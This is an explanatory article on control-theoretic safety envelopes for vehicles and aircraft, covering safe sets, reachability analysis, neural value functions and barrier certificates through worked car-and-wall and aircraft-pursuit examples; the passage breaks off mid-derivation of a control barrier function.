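# Control-theoretic safety envelopes as specifications for autonomous vehicles

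## What a safety envelope is

A safety envelope is a set of states from which a vehicle can still avoid harm, defined precisely enough that a computer can check whether a given state is in the set. The idea comes from control theory, the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how to steer physical systems over time. Engineers use such sets to keep cars in their lanes and spacecraft clear of one another. Since 2014, some F-16 fighters have carried a system of this kind, which takes over from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

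A car driving straight at a wall is enough to introduce the main concepts. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) uses this example in a tutorial for control engineers, and *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) works through the same problem with a robot.

### The car and the wall

The state of a system at a given moment is the list of numbers that, together with what the driver does next, determines its future. For this car, the state is the distance d to the wall, in metres, and the speed v towards the wall, in metres per second. The control input is the quantity that the driver or the computer sets directly, which here is the acceleration. Suppose the brakes can reduce the speed by at most 8 m/s every second, about what a good car manages on dry tarmac. The dynamics are the rules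 that turn the present state and input into a rate of change. Here, the distance falls at the rate v, and the speed falls at the rate the brakes impose, up to 8 m/s². Control engineers call this model a double integrator because adding up the acceleration over time gives the speed, and adding up the speed gives the position.

The failure set contains the states that count as harm in themselves. For the car, these are the states in which its position is at or past the wall. All other states make up the constraint set, including those in which the car may be about to crash.

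From speed v, full braking lasts v/8 seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the car needs v²/16 metres to stop. To stop within the remaining distance d, its speed must not exceed √(2 × 8 × d). With 100 m left, the limit is √1600, or 40 m/s (144 km/h). A car going 1 m/s faster needs 105 m to stop. After 100 m of full braking it is still moving at √(41² − 1600) = 9 m/s, so it collides at 32 km/h.

| Distance left | Speed towards the wall | Distance needed to stop | In the constraint set? | Can still avoid the wall? |
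|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 30 m/s | 56 m | yes | yes |
| 100 m | 40 m/s | 100 m | yes | yes, with nothing to spare |
| 100 m | 41 m/s | 105 m | yes | no |
| 2 m | 5 m/s | 1.6 m | yes | yes |
| 2 m | 28 m/s (100 km/h) | 48 m | yes | no |

Distance alone is a poor measure of safety. The car moving slowly 2 m from the wall is safer than the one doing 41 m/s at 100 m. The last row is an example from *The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020), which calls the vehicle "doomed" and notes that the doomed region grows with the square of the speed. *Inevitable collision states* defines such a state more generally as one from which a collision eventually occurs, whatever trajectory the system follows.

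The gap between the two right-hand columns matters in controller design because checking before every move that the next state lies outside the failure set does not guarantee safety. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) explains that the controller can still reach a state that has not failed but from which no permitted move will prevent failure. The car at 41 m/s is in such a state. With the brakes fully on, it passes the check for four seconds and then hits the wall.

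The same thing happens with aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues describe a wingman who must stay at least 30 m from the lead aircraft. The constraint set contains every arrangement in which the two aircraft are at least 30 m apart, including those in which the wingman is just outside that distance and closing too fast to turn, climb or descend out of the way.

### Invariance and the largest safe set

Control theorists use invariance to make "can still avoid crashing" exact. A set is invariant under a given controller if the system, once inside the set, never leaves it. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) accordingly defines a safe set as a subset of the constraint set. From every state in the subset, some permitted series of inputs keeps the system inside it for as long as the requirement applies, which here means for all time.

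For a car moving towards the wall, the states with d ≥ v²/16 pass this test. During a full-braking stop, d falls at the rate v, and v²/16 falls at the rate 2v × 8/16, which is also v. The margin d − v²/16 therefore stays constant, and the car stops with that much road left. If the driver brakes less hard, the margin shrinks, and once it falls below zero, braking cannot restore it.

A set can fail the test even if every state in it looks harmless. For example, the rule "stay at least 50 m from the wall and below 10 m/s" allows only states that leave ample room to stop. But a car 50 m from the wall and approaching it at just under 10 m/s needs about 6 m to stop, so it will break the 50 m rule whatever the driver does, which makes the rule useless as a boundary to enforce.

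The same car and wall have many safe sets. The union of any two safe sets is also safe, because whatever keeps the car inside either one also keeps it inside the union. There is therefore a single largest safe set, which contains all the others. Mathematicians call it the viability kernel, and Derajić calls it the maximal safe set. For the car, it consists of the states with d ≥ v²/16 when the car is approaching the wall, and every state in front of the wall in which the car is standing still or moving away.

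The size of a safe set matters because small ones are easy to find but of little use. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) point out in *The Safety Filter* that a robot in a static environment has an obvious safe set, which is all the positions in which it stands still without touching anything. It can stay safe by never moving, but it can't do most jobs that way. They also recall prototype self-driving cars that gave up on merging into moderately busy traffic and took the off-ramp instead. The largest safe set gives the vehicle as much freedom as physics allows.

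A vehicle cannot always stay safe by stopping, either. Wang and colleagues use a small car on a race track as their running example, and describe its state by two position coordinates, heading, speed and turn rate. Their constraint set requires a speed of at least 0.1 m/s, so a state is safe only if the car can keep driving round the track indefinitely. LaValle notes that a vehicle free to move in two dimensions can swerve round a small obstacle even when it could not stop in time. But an aeroplane that has flown into a cave of winding corridors may have no way of avoiding a collision. In that case, every state inside the cave is unsafe, as is every state outside from which the aeroplane cannot avoid entering.

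Hobbs and colleagues stress that invariance is a property of the vehicle and its controller together. A driver who never brakes is safe only when standing still or moving away. At 100 m, a driver who never brakes harder than 4 m/s² is safe up to about 28 m/s, and one who will brake fully is safe up to 40 m/s. The largest safe set doesn't depend on a particular controller, because it is defined using the best control that the limits permit.

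They also write the car's largest safe set in a normalised form, with the wall at x₁ = 0 and a braking limit of 1. The position x₁ is negative in front of the wall, so that −x₁ is the distance left, and the velocity x₂ is positive towards the wall:

- h = −2x₁ − x₂² when the car is moving towards the wall (x₂ > 0);
- h = −x₁ when it is standing still or moving away (x₂ ≤ 0).

The set consists of all states in which h is zero or positive. The first line restates the stopping condition. With a braking limit of 1, the stopping distance is x₂²/2, and doubling and rearranging x₂²/2 ≤ −x₁ gives −2x₁ − x₂² ≥ 0. The earlier car fits this form if lengths are measured in units of 8 m, which turns its braking limit of 8 m/s² into 1. The 100 m become 12.5 units and the 40 m/s become 5 units per second, so h = 25 − 25 = 0 and the car is on the boundary of the set. At 30 m/s h is about 10.9, and at 41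 m/s it is about −1.3.

On the boundary, the car stops with its bumper against the wall, which the convention counts as safe. To address this, Derajić builds a physical margin into the distance, so a value of zero means the margin is used up but the car is still short of the wall.

### The envelope as a specification

A specification states what a system must do in terms that can be checked. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) collects the corresponding definitions from industrial standards. In those standards, harm is physical injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment, and risk combines the severity of harm with its probability. A safety specification is a document that sets out what the system should do, which hazards the developers have identified and how they mean to deal with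 them. A safety envelope is much narrower. It covers only one kind of harm, but it gives a yes-or-no answer for every state the model can represent. Anyone given d and v can calculate h and check its sign, so people will disagree about the answer only if someone has made an arithmetic mistake, which is not true of an instruction such as "keep a sensible distance".

The answer also doesn't depend on who or what is driving, because −2x₁ − x₂² has no term for the driver's intentions or skill, or for how a computer chose its command. A manufacturer can therefore replace the driving software and keep the same envelope. Derajić notes that one safety mechanism based on such a set can supervise a conventional planner, a learned policy or a human operator without requiring changes to any of them.

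The envelope is valid only for the braking and road conditions assumed in calculating it. On a wet surface that halves the available braking to 4 m/s², the highest safe speed 100 m from the wall drops from 40 to 28 m/s, and a car that relied on the old limit would hit the wall at 28 m/s. A half-second delay before the brakes act would lower the dry-road limit to about 36 m/s. Hsu and colleagues answer the complaint that safety guarantees promise the impossible by explaining that a guarantee states the conditions under which a particular system will not suffer a specified class of failure. The car industry calls these conditions the operational design domain, which can include weather, time of day and type of road.

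A safety envelope can be mathematically perfect and still allow harms that nobody included in the failure set. The wall envelope, for example, does not account for a pedestrian between the car and the wall. Hess and colleagues consider a complete specification impractical for open environments such as road traffic, where the possible events are too many and too varied to list in advance.

Engineers therefore distinguish verification, which checks whether the system meets the requirement, from validation, which checks whether the requirement was the right one. NASA's systems engineering guidance words these questions as "Was the end product realized right?" and "Was the right end product realized?" For the car, verification means showing by calculation, track tests or both that the braking system never lets h fall below zero. Validation takes place under realistic conditions with the people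 who will use the product, and it can fail even when verification has succeeded. For example, a system that waits until h reaches zero and then brakes at the limit for five seconds meets the requirement, but few passengers would be willing to ride in it again. Hobbs and colleagues use the term model validation for a further check, on how well the equations describe the real vehicle. The model fails this check on a wet road because the proof, though still valid, assumes stronger braking than the car can achieve there.

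It is difficult to verify a vehicle's safety before it enters service when the driver is a person or a large piece of learned software, because nobody can examine everything that such a driver might do. Run-time assurance instead adds a simpler component that monitors the moving vehicle and overrides the driver when necessary for safety. Hobbs and colleagues describe a primary controller that proposes an input and an assurance mechanism that either passes it through unaltered or changes it to keep the state inside the safe set. For the car, this means leaving the driver alone while h is comfortably positive and braking as it nears zero. Only the mechanism needs rigorous proof, and the proof gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complicated, though Hobbs and colleagues warn that this does not justify using a primary controller that nobody trusts. ASTM's *Standard Practice for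 Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) presents the approach as an alternative to design-time assurance for aircraft functions that are hard to certify by traditional methods. The architecture has a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function, and a human may serve as either the supervised complex function or the recovery function. Derajić points out that the protection is only as good as the safe set and the model behind it, so a mechanism that assumes 8 m/s² of braking will brake too late on a wet road.

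## Reachable sets and the states from which a crash cannot be avoided

A few lines of arithmetic give the largest safe set for the car and the wall, but most vehicles have no such formula. An aircraft can turn as well as slow down, wind pushes it around, and the obstacle may be another aircraft that is also turning. Reachability analysis is the part of control theory that computes safe sets for such vehicles by working out which states can lead to which others.

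### Forward and backward reachable sets

A forward reachable set contains every state the vehicle might be in after a given time, starting from a known state or group of states. If the car is 100 m from the wall at 30 m/s and the driver may brake at anything from 0 to 8 m/s², then two seconds later it is between 40 and 56 m from the wall and moving at between 14 and 30 m/s. Engineers compute forward sets when they know a vehicle's starting state and want to know whether it could reach an unsafe one, or when they must allow for everything another road user might do.

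A backward reachable set is computed back from the failure set and contains the states from which the vehicle will enter it whatever the controller does. It is therefore everything outside the largest safe set. An override system needs the backward set because a forward set does not show whether a crash can still be avoided. Over four seconds, the forward set of the car 100 m from the wall at 30 m/s includes hitting the wall, since the car would cover 120 m if the driver never braked. But the car needs only 56 m to stop, so its current state is not in the backward set and the system does not need to take over yet.

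Most reachability calculations cover a limited period. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the backward reachable set, which contains the states that lead into the target at the end of that period, from the backward reachable tube, which contains those that lead into it at any time during the period. Safety analysis nearly always needs the tube, because a car that hits a wall partway through the period has crashed even if the model places it clear of the wall at the end. Other papers use "set" for both, including *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005).

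The target can also be a state the pilot wants to reach. Van Oort (2011), in *Adaptive Backstepping Control and Safety Analysis for Modern Fighter Aircraft*, computed two sets for the up-and-down motion of a model F-16: the forward set, which holds the states the aircraft can reach from trim (steady, balanced flight), and the backward set, which holds the states from which it can return to trim. Moving the centre of gravity towards the tail made the aircraft more manoeuvrable but harder to return to trim. A loss of hydraulic pressure, which limits how far the tail surfaces can move, severely reduced what the aircraft could do at low airspeed.

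### The safety value function

To find the states from which failure is unavoidable, engineers compute a safety value V(s) for every state s. Let ℓ(s) be the distance to failure in state s, positive outside the failure set and negative inside it. V(s) is the smallest value of ℓ the vehicle will reach from s onwards under the best possible control. If V(s) is negative, even the best control ends in failure. The states where V(s) is zero or positive make up the largest safe set, so V can serve as the safety function h.

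The value obeys a recursion, a rule that defines V at one state by its values at others:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over actions of V(next state) }

The value of a state is the smaller of ℓ(s) and the largest value the controller can reach at the next step, because the vehicle's worst moment is either now or later. The action that reaches this largest value is also the best one to take in an emergency. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) extends this recursion to robots that learn a model of the world from camera images.

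In a toy example, a car's distance d and speed v are whole numbers. Before each move, the driver either cuts the speed by 1 or leaves it alone, and the car then moves forward by its new speed. The car crashes when d falls below 0, so ℓ = d. From speed 4, braking before every move carries the car forward by 3, 2, 1 and then 0, so it needs a distance of at least 6 to avoid a crash.

The calculation begins by setting V equal to ℓ at every state. In each round, it then applies the recursion to every state, using the values from the round before.

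| State | ℓ | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 6, v = 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| d = 5, v = 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| d = 2, v = 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| d = 0, v = 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| d = −1, v = 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Only the last state in the table is a crash. In round 1, the state d = 0, v = 2 turns negative because even after braking to speed 1 the car ends up at d = −1. In round 2, d = 2, v = 3 turns negative because its best next state is d = 0, v = 2. In round 3, d = 5, v = 4 turns negative. A car in that state still has five units of road ahead, but it will crash within three moves whatever the driver does. With one more unit of road, it could stop exactly at the wall.

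Each round looks one move further ahead. A controller that checked only two moves ahead would accept d = 5, v = 4 as safe, with a score of 0, and detect the error only when it was too late to brake. Further rounds do not change the numbers in this table, which settle at V = d − v(v − 1)/2 for a moving car.

### Wind and other aircraft as opponents

So far nothing but the driver has affected the car. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, use a version of the recursion with a second player, the disturbance, which picks whatever is worst for the vehicle within fixed limits:

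V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over actions, min over disturbances, of V(next state) }

Suppose that a gust can carry the toy car one unit further on any move in which it is still rolling. From speed 4 it rolls for three moves, so it now needs 9 units to stop instead of 6. A car that keeps the extra 3 units is safe even if a gust comes on every move. The disturbance can represent wind, errors in the model or the actions of another aircraft's pilot, and the calculation requires limits on it but no probabilities.

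Real vehicles move continuously. As the time step shrinks towards zero, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation, which relates the slopes of V in time and in each state variable. It is named after Hamilton and Jacobi, and also after Isaacs, who studied games of pursuit, when there is an opponent:

min{ ℓ − V, ∂V/∂t + H } = 0, where H = max over controls, min over disturbances, of ∇V · f

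The term f is the rate of change of the state, and ∇V contains the slope of V with respect to each state variable. Their dot product is the rate at which V changes as the vehicle moves, and H is the best rate the controller can guarantee against the worst disturbance. The equation keeps V from rising above ℓ. Wherever V is below ℓ, the worst moment is still to come, and V stays constant until then if the controller and the disturbance both act optimally.

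The example of the car and the wall satisfies this equation. With no time limit, ∂V/∂t is zero. For a car moving towards the wall, V is the margin d − v²/16. Full braking keeps that margin constant and no other input can raise it, so H is also zero.

The equation often has no smooth solution, because V can have kinks, for instance where swerving left and swerving right are equally good. Mathematicians therefore use a generalised solution called the viscosity solution, and Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin proved that the states where it is zero or negative are exactly the backward reachable set. In their version, the opponent can react to the controller's present input but not to future ones. They gave the opponent this slight advantage so that any error would enlarge the unsafe set, which makes the calculation somewhat pessimistic. For example, if engineers know an aircraft's weight only to within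 a tonne and treat the uncertainty as an opponent, the calculation allows for a weight that jumps between the two extremes from moment to moment.

### The two-aircraft game

Mitchell and colleagues tested their method on a pursuit game that has become a standard example. Two aircraft fly at the same altitude, each at a constant speed, and each pilot controls only the rate of turn, up to a limit. The pursuer tries to come within a set distance of the evader, and the evader tries to stay farther away. The backward reachable set contains the positions from which the pursuer can get that close whatever the evader does.

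Each aircraft has two position coordinates and a heading, which makes six variables. But a collision depends only on where the aircraft are relative to each other, so three are enough: how far the pursuer is ahead of the evader (x), how far it is to the evader's left (y) and the difference between their headings (ψ). With speeds v and turn rates ω, and the subscripts e for evader and p for pursuer, these change as follows:

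- dx/dt = −vₑ + vₚ cos ψ + ωₑ y
- dy/dt = vₚ sin ψ − ωₑ x
- dψ/dt = ωₚ − ωₑ

The term −vₑ accounts for the evader's forward motion, which brings everything ahead of it closer. The terms in ωₑ account for its turning, which rotates the positions of everything around it in its own frame. In these coordinates the failure set is a cylinder, because the aircraft can be too close at any difference in heading. The program computes backwards in time from the cylinder until the set stops growing. The resulting set extends far in front of the evader but hardly at all behind it.

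For two identical aircraft, points on the exact boundary of the reachable set can be calculated using game theory, so Mitchell and colleagues could measure the error in their computed boundary. Across about 240,000 of these points, the average error was less than 3% of the grid spacing, and the largest was about one grid spacing.

They then tried the method on records from the air traffic control centre for northern California and Nevada, where controllers must keep aircraft more than five nautical miles apart. For each pair of aircraft they played the game twice, swapping the roles the second time, and reported a conflict if either aircraft was inside the other's set. In about 1,600 cases the method caught every potential conflict and gave three false alarms.

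Unlike the pursuer in the game, an airliner is not trying to get close to the other aircraft. If it is in the other's set, its pilot could force the two too close together, which is a good reason to alert a controller but doesn't mean a collision is coming. The model also leaves out altitude, so it can't represent a climb or descent that would resolve a conflict. When a flight from Philadelphia to San Francisco came into conflict with another from Anchorage to Los Angeles, the controller resolved it by telling the first to descend to 24,000 feet.

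### The cost of each extra variable

The usual way to solve the equation is to lay a grid over the state space, store a value of V at each point and update all the values step by step. With 100 points per variable, each extra variable multiplies the work by 100, a problem researchers call the curse of dimensionality.

| Variables | Grid cells | Memory, at 8 bytes per cell | Time for one update, at a billion cells per second |
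|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10⁶ (a million) | 8 MB | a thousandth of a second |
| 5 | 10¹⁰ | 80 GB | 10 seconds |
| 6 | 10¹² | 8 TB | 17 minutes |
| 8 | 10¹⁶ | 80,000 TB | 116 days |

A full solution takes many updates. In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could work interactively with up to three variables, while four or five were slow but feasible. A computer 100 times as fast can handle only one more variable. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) still describes grid methods as accurate but restricted to relatively low-dimensional systems.

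Using relative coordinates cut the grid for the two-aircraft game from 10¹² cells to 10⁶ without changing the answer, which helped more than any hardware could have. Such savings depend on the problem. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) points out that exact methods can handle more than a few variables only when the vehicle's dynamics split into self-contained parts.

### Over-approximation

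Engineers who can't compute the unsafe set exactly can look for an over-approximation, a larger set that is certain to contain it. For the toy car, the rule "keep d at or above v²/2" gives one. At speed 4 the rule requires a distance of 8, when 6 would be enough, so it treats d = 6 and d = 7 as unsafe although the car could still stop. Every state that satisfies the rule is safe, but the vehicle has less freedom to move than it could safely have.

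The direction of an error matters more than its size, because counting a safe state as lost only causes an unnecessary intervention, while counting a lost state as safe can destroy the vehicle. Grid methods don't automatically err on the cautious side. Mitchell and colleagues designed theirs to be as accurate as possible and warn that it can err in either direction. If the largest possible error is known, a correction can restore the guarantee. For example, if the computed V may be too high by as much as 1, the system can treat every state with V below 1 as lost.

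Programs also often over-approximate forward sets by enclosing them in simple shapes such as polyhedra or ellipsoids. In their 2005 survey of the alternatives, Mitchell and colleagues judged that these methods might cope better with many variables. But the polyhedral methods could not handle an opponent, the ellipsoidal ones worked only for linear dynamics, and most had trouble with vehicles with nonlinear dynamics.

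### Neural networks in place of the grid

A neural network can represent V without a grid. The best-known method is DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin published in 2021. The network takes a state and a time and returns a value. Training picks random states and times, measures how far the network is from satisfying the Hamilton–Jacobi equation there, and adjusts the network to reduce this error, called the residual. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes two details that help: the formula for V makes it equal ℓ exactly at the final moment, and training works gradually backwards from there, much like the rounds of the toy calculation.

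This approach loses the guarantee because the network is exact only if it satisfies the equation everywhere, and in practice some residual always remains. Givens and colleagues explain that ordinary training penalises errors in both directions equally, so the network can overestimate V and classify lost states as safe. They changed the training to favour cautious errors. In the six-variable form of the two-aircraft game, which can be checked against the three-variable solution, DeepReach classified 1.2% of lost states as safe, compared with 0.06% for the new method. The share of safe states wrongly classified as lost rose from 0.3% to 0.65%.

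They also let the networks take control of an evader that otherwise flew straight. Every run started from a state that the exact solution had confirmed as safe, so a perfect safety function would have prevented every collision.

| Two-aircraft game | No override | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three variables, pursuer always turns towards the evader | 17.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Three variables, pursuer uses a learned strategy | 21.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
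| Six variables, pursuer always turns towards the evader | 14.0% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Six variables, pursuer uses a learned strategy | 16.0% | 9.8% | 7.8% |

The physical problem is the same in every row. With three extra variables that don't change the problem, the evader collided in nearly 8% of runs against the stronger pursuer, even under the cautious network.

Researchers have since trained networks on far larger systems. Feng and colleagues went up to 80 variables, using a test system in which one uncontrolled variable influences the 79 that the controller can steer. Their network classified about 2% of the failing states as good. They could measure this error because the system splits into simple parts and so has an exact solution, but that simplicity also makes it a poor guide to an aircraft with 80 interdependent variables. Neither Givens and colleagues nor Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026),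 in *Contract2Reach*, had an exact solution to compare with for a drone with 13 variables.

A method can have a good average score and still get the safe boundary seriously wrong in places. Lee and colleagues tested several methods on a 40-variable version of the same system and compared each method's safe boundary with the true one on 100 flat slices through the state space. An improved DeepReach did best by volume, with only 0.25% of the states it classified as safe leading to failure. Yet its boundary had the wrong number of curves on 72 of the slices and was missing on nine. These errors barely affected the score because the slices are such a tiny part of a 40-dimensional space. Lee and colleagues' own method got the number of curves wrong on 27 slices and produced a boundary on every slice, but 3% of the states it classified as safe led to failure.

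Testing the trained network on many random states can recover some assurance. For a drone with 13 state variables flying through a gate, Feng and colleagues certified 3.65% of the state space as safe. The share is small partly because a crash is unavoidable from most random starting states. The certificate means that at most 1% of the states in the certified region lead to failure, with a one in ten billion chance that the testing was misleading. It does not identify which states those are, and the drone could end up in one by chance or because an opponent steered it there.

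A full proof has to cover every state, including unsampled ones. Solanki and colleagues used an automated solver to prove that a network's residual stays below a fixed bound across the region of interest. This bound limits the error in V, and shifting the boundary by the maximum error gives a true over-approximation. Their example was a double integrator, the same two-variable model as the car and the wall, with a network of only 16 neurons. The solver took about an hour and a half to prove their tightest bound, and they could not train the network well enough to tighten it by another 10%.

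By October 2026 such proofs covered systems with up to six variables. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) proves safe regions for five systems, from a pendulum with two variables to a robot arm with six, using networks with two layers of 32 units. Training and proof together took under two minutes for the pendulum and about half an hour for the arm. The proven region covered 97% of the truly safe states for the pendulum, 70% for the arm and 45% for a pole balanced on a moving cart. The proofs assume one fixed controller and use a second neural network to describe each system's motion, so they apply to the real machine only to the extent that this network matches it.

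## Barrier certificates and proofs that a boundary is never crossed

A barrier certificate is a function used to prove that a vehicle starting from known states will never enter the failure set. It defines a boundary that separates those states from the failure set and that the vehicle cannot cross. Any such boundary is enough to answer many safety questions, so engineers don't always need reachability analysis to find the exact edge of the largest safe set, which often takes too much computation.

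### Nagumo's condition

A vehicle's state changes continuously, so it can leave a set only through the edge. Let h be a safety function that is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. If h is not decreasing at any state on the edge, the vehicle cannot leave. The mathematician Mitio Nagumo worked out conditions of this kind in a 1942 German-language paper, which Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) gives the modern form, in which a set is invariant under a given controller exactly when dh/dt ≥ 0 at every state where h = 0.

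For the car and the wall, h can be the stopping margin d − v²/16. If the car brakes at a m/s², then

dh/dt = v(a/8 − 1)

Nagumo's condition therefore requires a moving car to brake at 8 m/s² or harder, but only when the car is on the edge.

The theorem also needs the slope of h to be non-zero on the edge. For example, d³ has the same sign as d, so it also shows whether the car has passed the wall, but its slope is zero at d = 0. When the car drives towards the wall at a constant speed v, d³ changes at the rate −3d²v, which is zero at d = 0. The condition therefore holds on the edge even though the car goes through the wall. One of Nagumo's theorems rules out this case by requiring h to be strictly rising on the edge.

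### The three conditions of a barrier certificate

Prajna and Jadbabaie introduced barrier certificates for hybrid systems in 2004, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*. A hybrid system combines continuous motion with sudden switches, such as a controller turning on. For continuous motion alone, there are three conditions:

1. h is zero or positive at every state in which the vehicle may start.
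2. h is negative at every state in the failure set.
3. Wherever h is zero, dh/dt is zero or positive, whatever the disturbances do within their limits.

Prajna and Jadbabaie write the conditions in terms of B = −h. In the proof, the first condition ensures that h starts at zero or above, and the third ensures that it never becomes negative. Every failure state has a negative h, so the vehicle never reaches one.

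Suppose the car starts 100 m from the wall at any speed up to 40 m/s and brakes fully. The margin h = d − v²/16 is then zero or positive at the start, and it would be negative past the wall, where d is negative. As the car brakes, h changes at the rate v(a/8 − 1), which is never negative if the deceleration a is at least 8 m/s². So h never falls below zero, and the car never passes the wall. The same proof covers brakes whose strength varies unpredictably, as long as the deceleration never drops below 8 m/s².

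Read literally, the third condition is too weak, because d³ passes all three tests for a car that never brakes. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020) tightens it by requiring h to be strictly rising wherever it is zero. Prajna and Jadbabaie also give a stronger variant that rules this out, in which h must never fall at any state. The braking car satisfies this variant because its margin never shrinks.

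### Why checking takes less work than computing a reachable set

A program can check a barrier certificate using only the dynamics at each state, which give the direction and speed of the motion at that instant. It doesn't have to simulate a trajectory or choose how far ahead to look, whereas computing a reachable set requires following the motion through time.

In one of Prajna and Jadbabaie's examples, a system with two variables starts somewhere in a small disc, and the task is to prove that it never enters another disc. The starting disc contains an unstable equilibrium. A system that starts close enough to this point can stay near it arbitrarily long before moving away, so no calculation that stops after a fixed time covers every case exactly. A barrier certificate of degree four proves that the system never enters the second disc, however long it runs.

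The dynamics in that example also contain a constant that engineers know only to within 10%. Treating it as a disturbance would be needlessly pessimistic, because a disturbance can vary over time. Prajna and Jadbabaie instead let the certificate depend on the constant, so the proof covers every value in that range, provided the value stays fixed. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* extends the method to random disturbances, where the certificate gives an upper limit on the probability of reaching the failure set.

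More than one certificate can also prove the same system safe. A method that computes the largest safe set has to locate that set's edge accurately everywhere, but a certificate's boundary can lie anywhere between the starting states and the failure set, and a simple curve is often enough.

However, the conditions must hold at infinitely many states, and Prajna and Jadbabaie warn that even proving that a given function satisfies them is hard in general. If h and the dynamics are polynomials, the task reduces to proving that certain polynomials are never negative. That problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

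### Searching with sums of squares

A polynomial that is a sum of squares is never negative. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² equals (x − y)² + y². Not every nonnegative polynomial can be written this way, but a computer can search for such a form efficiently using semidefinite programming, a well-understood type of optimisation. Prajna and Jadbabaie use this method to find certificates as well as to check them.

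The engineer first chooses a template, such as all polynomials of degree four or less, and leaves the coefficients unknown. Each condition then becomes a requirement that some expression is a sum of squares. For the second condition, let g be a polynomial that is zero or positive throughout the failure set, and ε a small positive number. The program looks for a sum of squares σ that makes

−h − ε − σg

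a sum of squares too. In a failure state σg cannot be negative, so −h must be at least ε, and h is negative as required.

For the car, let the failure set be every position at least 1 cm past the wall, so that g = −d − 0.01. With ε = 0.01 and σ = 1, the expression becomes (v²/16 − d) − 0.01 + d + 0.01. This simplifies to v²/16, which is the square of v/4.

For a polynomial of fixed degree, the computation required grows much more slowly with the number of variables than it does for a grid. A polynomial of degree four in eight variables has 495 coefficients, while a grid with 100 points per variable has 10¹⁶ points.

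The condition on dh/dt is the hardest to handle because it applies only where h is zero, and those points are unknown until the program has found h. The stronger variant, in which h never falls anywhere, avoids this problem and lets the program search for h directly, but it rules out many valid certificates. Prajna and Jadbabaie therefore start with the stronger variant and then improve the result by alternating between two steps. They fix h and adjust the multipliers, such as σ, then fix some of the multipliers and adjust h.

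One example applies this method to a system with three variables and a controller that switches on when one of them grows too large. The aim was to prove that this variable never exceeds 5 in magnitude under any disturbance up to 1. The first round proved this only for disturbances up to 0.005, the second for disturbances up to 0.625, and the third for disturbances up to 1. The process can also get stuck at a result that is not the best possible.

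The check doesn't depend on how the certificate was found, so the search can use unreliable methods. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model proposes certificates, which are then tested by either the proof checker Lean or an SMT solver, which looks for values that make a formula false.

### What a failed search shows

If the search finds a certificate and the check succeeds, the system is safe within the model. A failed search is harder to interpret. *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Rantzer, 2005) begins with a case where it is conclusive. A system with four states starts in state 1 and can move from 1 to 2, and from 2 to either 3 or 4. State 4 is the failure. In this finite version, h must be non-negative at state 1, negative at state 4, and must not fall along any move. This is impossible, because h at state 4 would have to be at least as high as at state 1. The missing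 certificate therefore proves that an unsafe path exists, which is the path from 1 to 2 to 4. If the move from 2 to 4 were reversed, h = 0 at states 1, 2 and 3 and h = −1 at state 4 would be a certificate.

A similar theorem holds for continuous systems. If a system is safe and meets certain technical conditions, it has a smooth certificate. The main condition is that some function falls steadily along every possible motion in the region, which rules out regions where the system can come to rest. Engineers can often cut out a small area around the resting point and apply the theorem to what remains.

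But a smooth function need not be a polynomial of degree four, and a computer search covers only the functions that fit its template. The result also depends on the exact condition the program imposes. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) gives a system for which a circle of radius 0.2 is a valid barrier under one form of the condition, while a stricter form allows no certificate of degree two or less. According to *On Completeness of SDP-Based Barrier Certificate Synthesis over Unbounded Domains* (2023), the sum-of-squares conditions capture every polynomial certificate when the region is bounded, but can miss valid ones when it is unbounded. A failed search alone therefore doesn't show whether the vehicle is unsafe, the template is too simple or the condition is too strict.

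### From a proof to a safety filter

A barrier certificate applies to a vehicle with a fixed controller. A control barrier function uses the same mathematics to correct the input while the vehicle is moving, so the driver can be a person or unverified software.

Early versions required an input that keeps h from ever falling. In the normalised car-and-wall system, with position x₁, speed x₂ and an acceleration u between −1 and 1, the function h = −2x₁ − x₂² changes at the rate

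dh/dt = −2x₂(1 + u)

For a car moving towards the wall, this is negative unless u = −1. The rule would therefore force the car to brake as hard as it could whenever it moved forward, even a kilometre from the wall. The rule is safe, but it never lets the car use any of its margin.

Ames and colleagues describe the modern condition, which lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. In its simplest form it is

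dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. At worst, h then shrinks exponentially, like e^(−γt), and never reaches zero. On the edge, where h = 0, the condition is the same as Nagumo's. For the car it becomes −2x₂(1 + u) ≥ −γh, and solving for u gives

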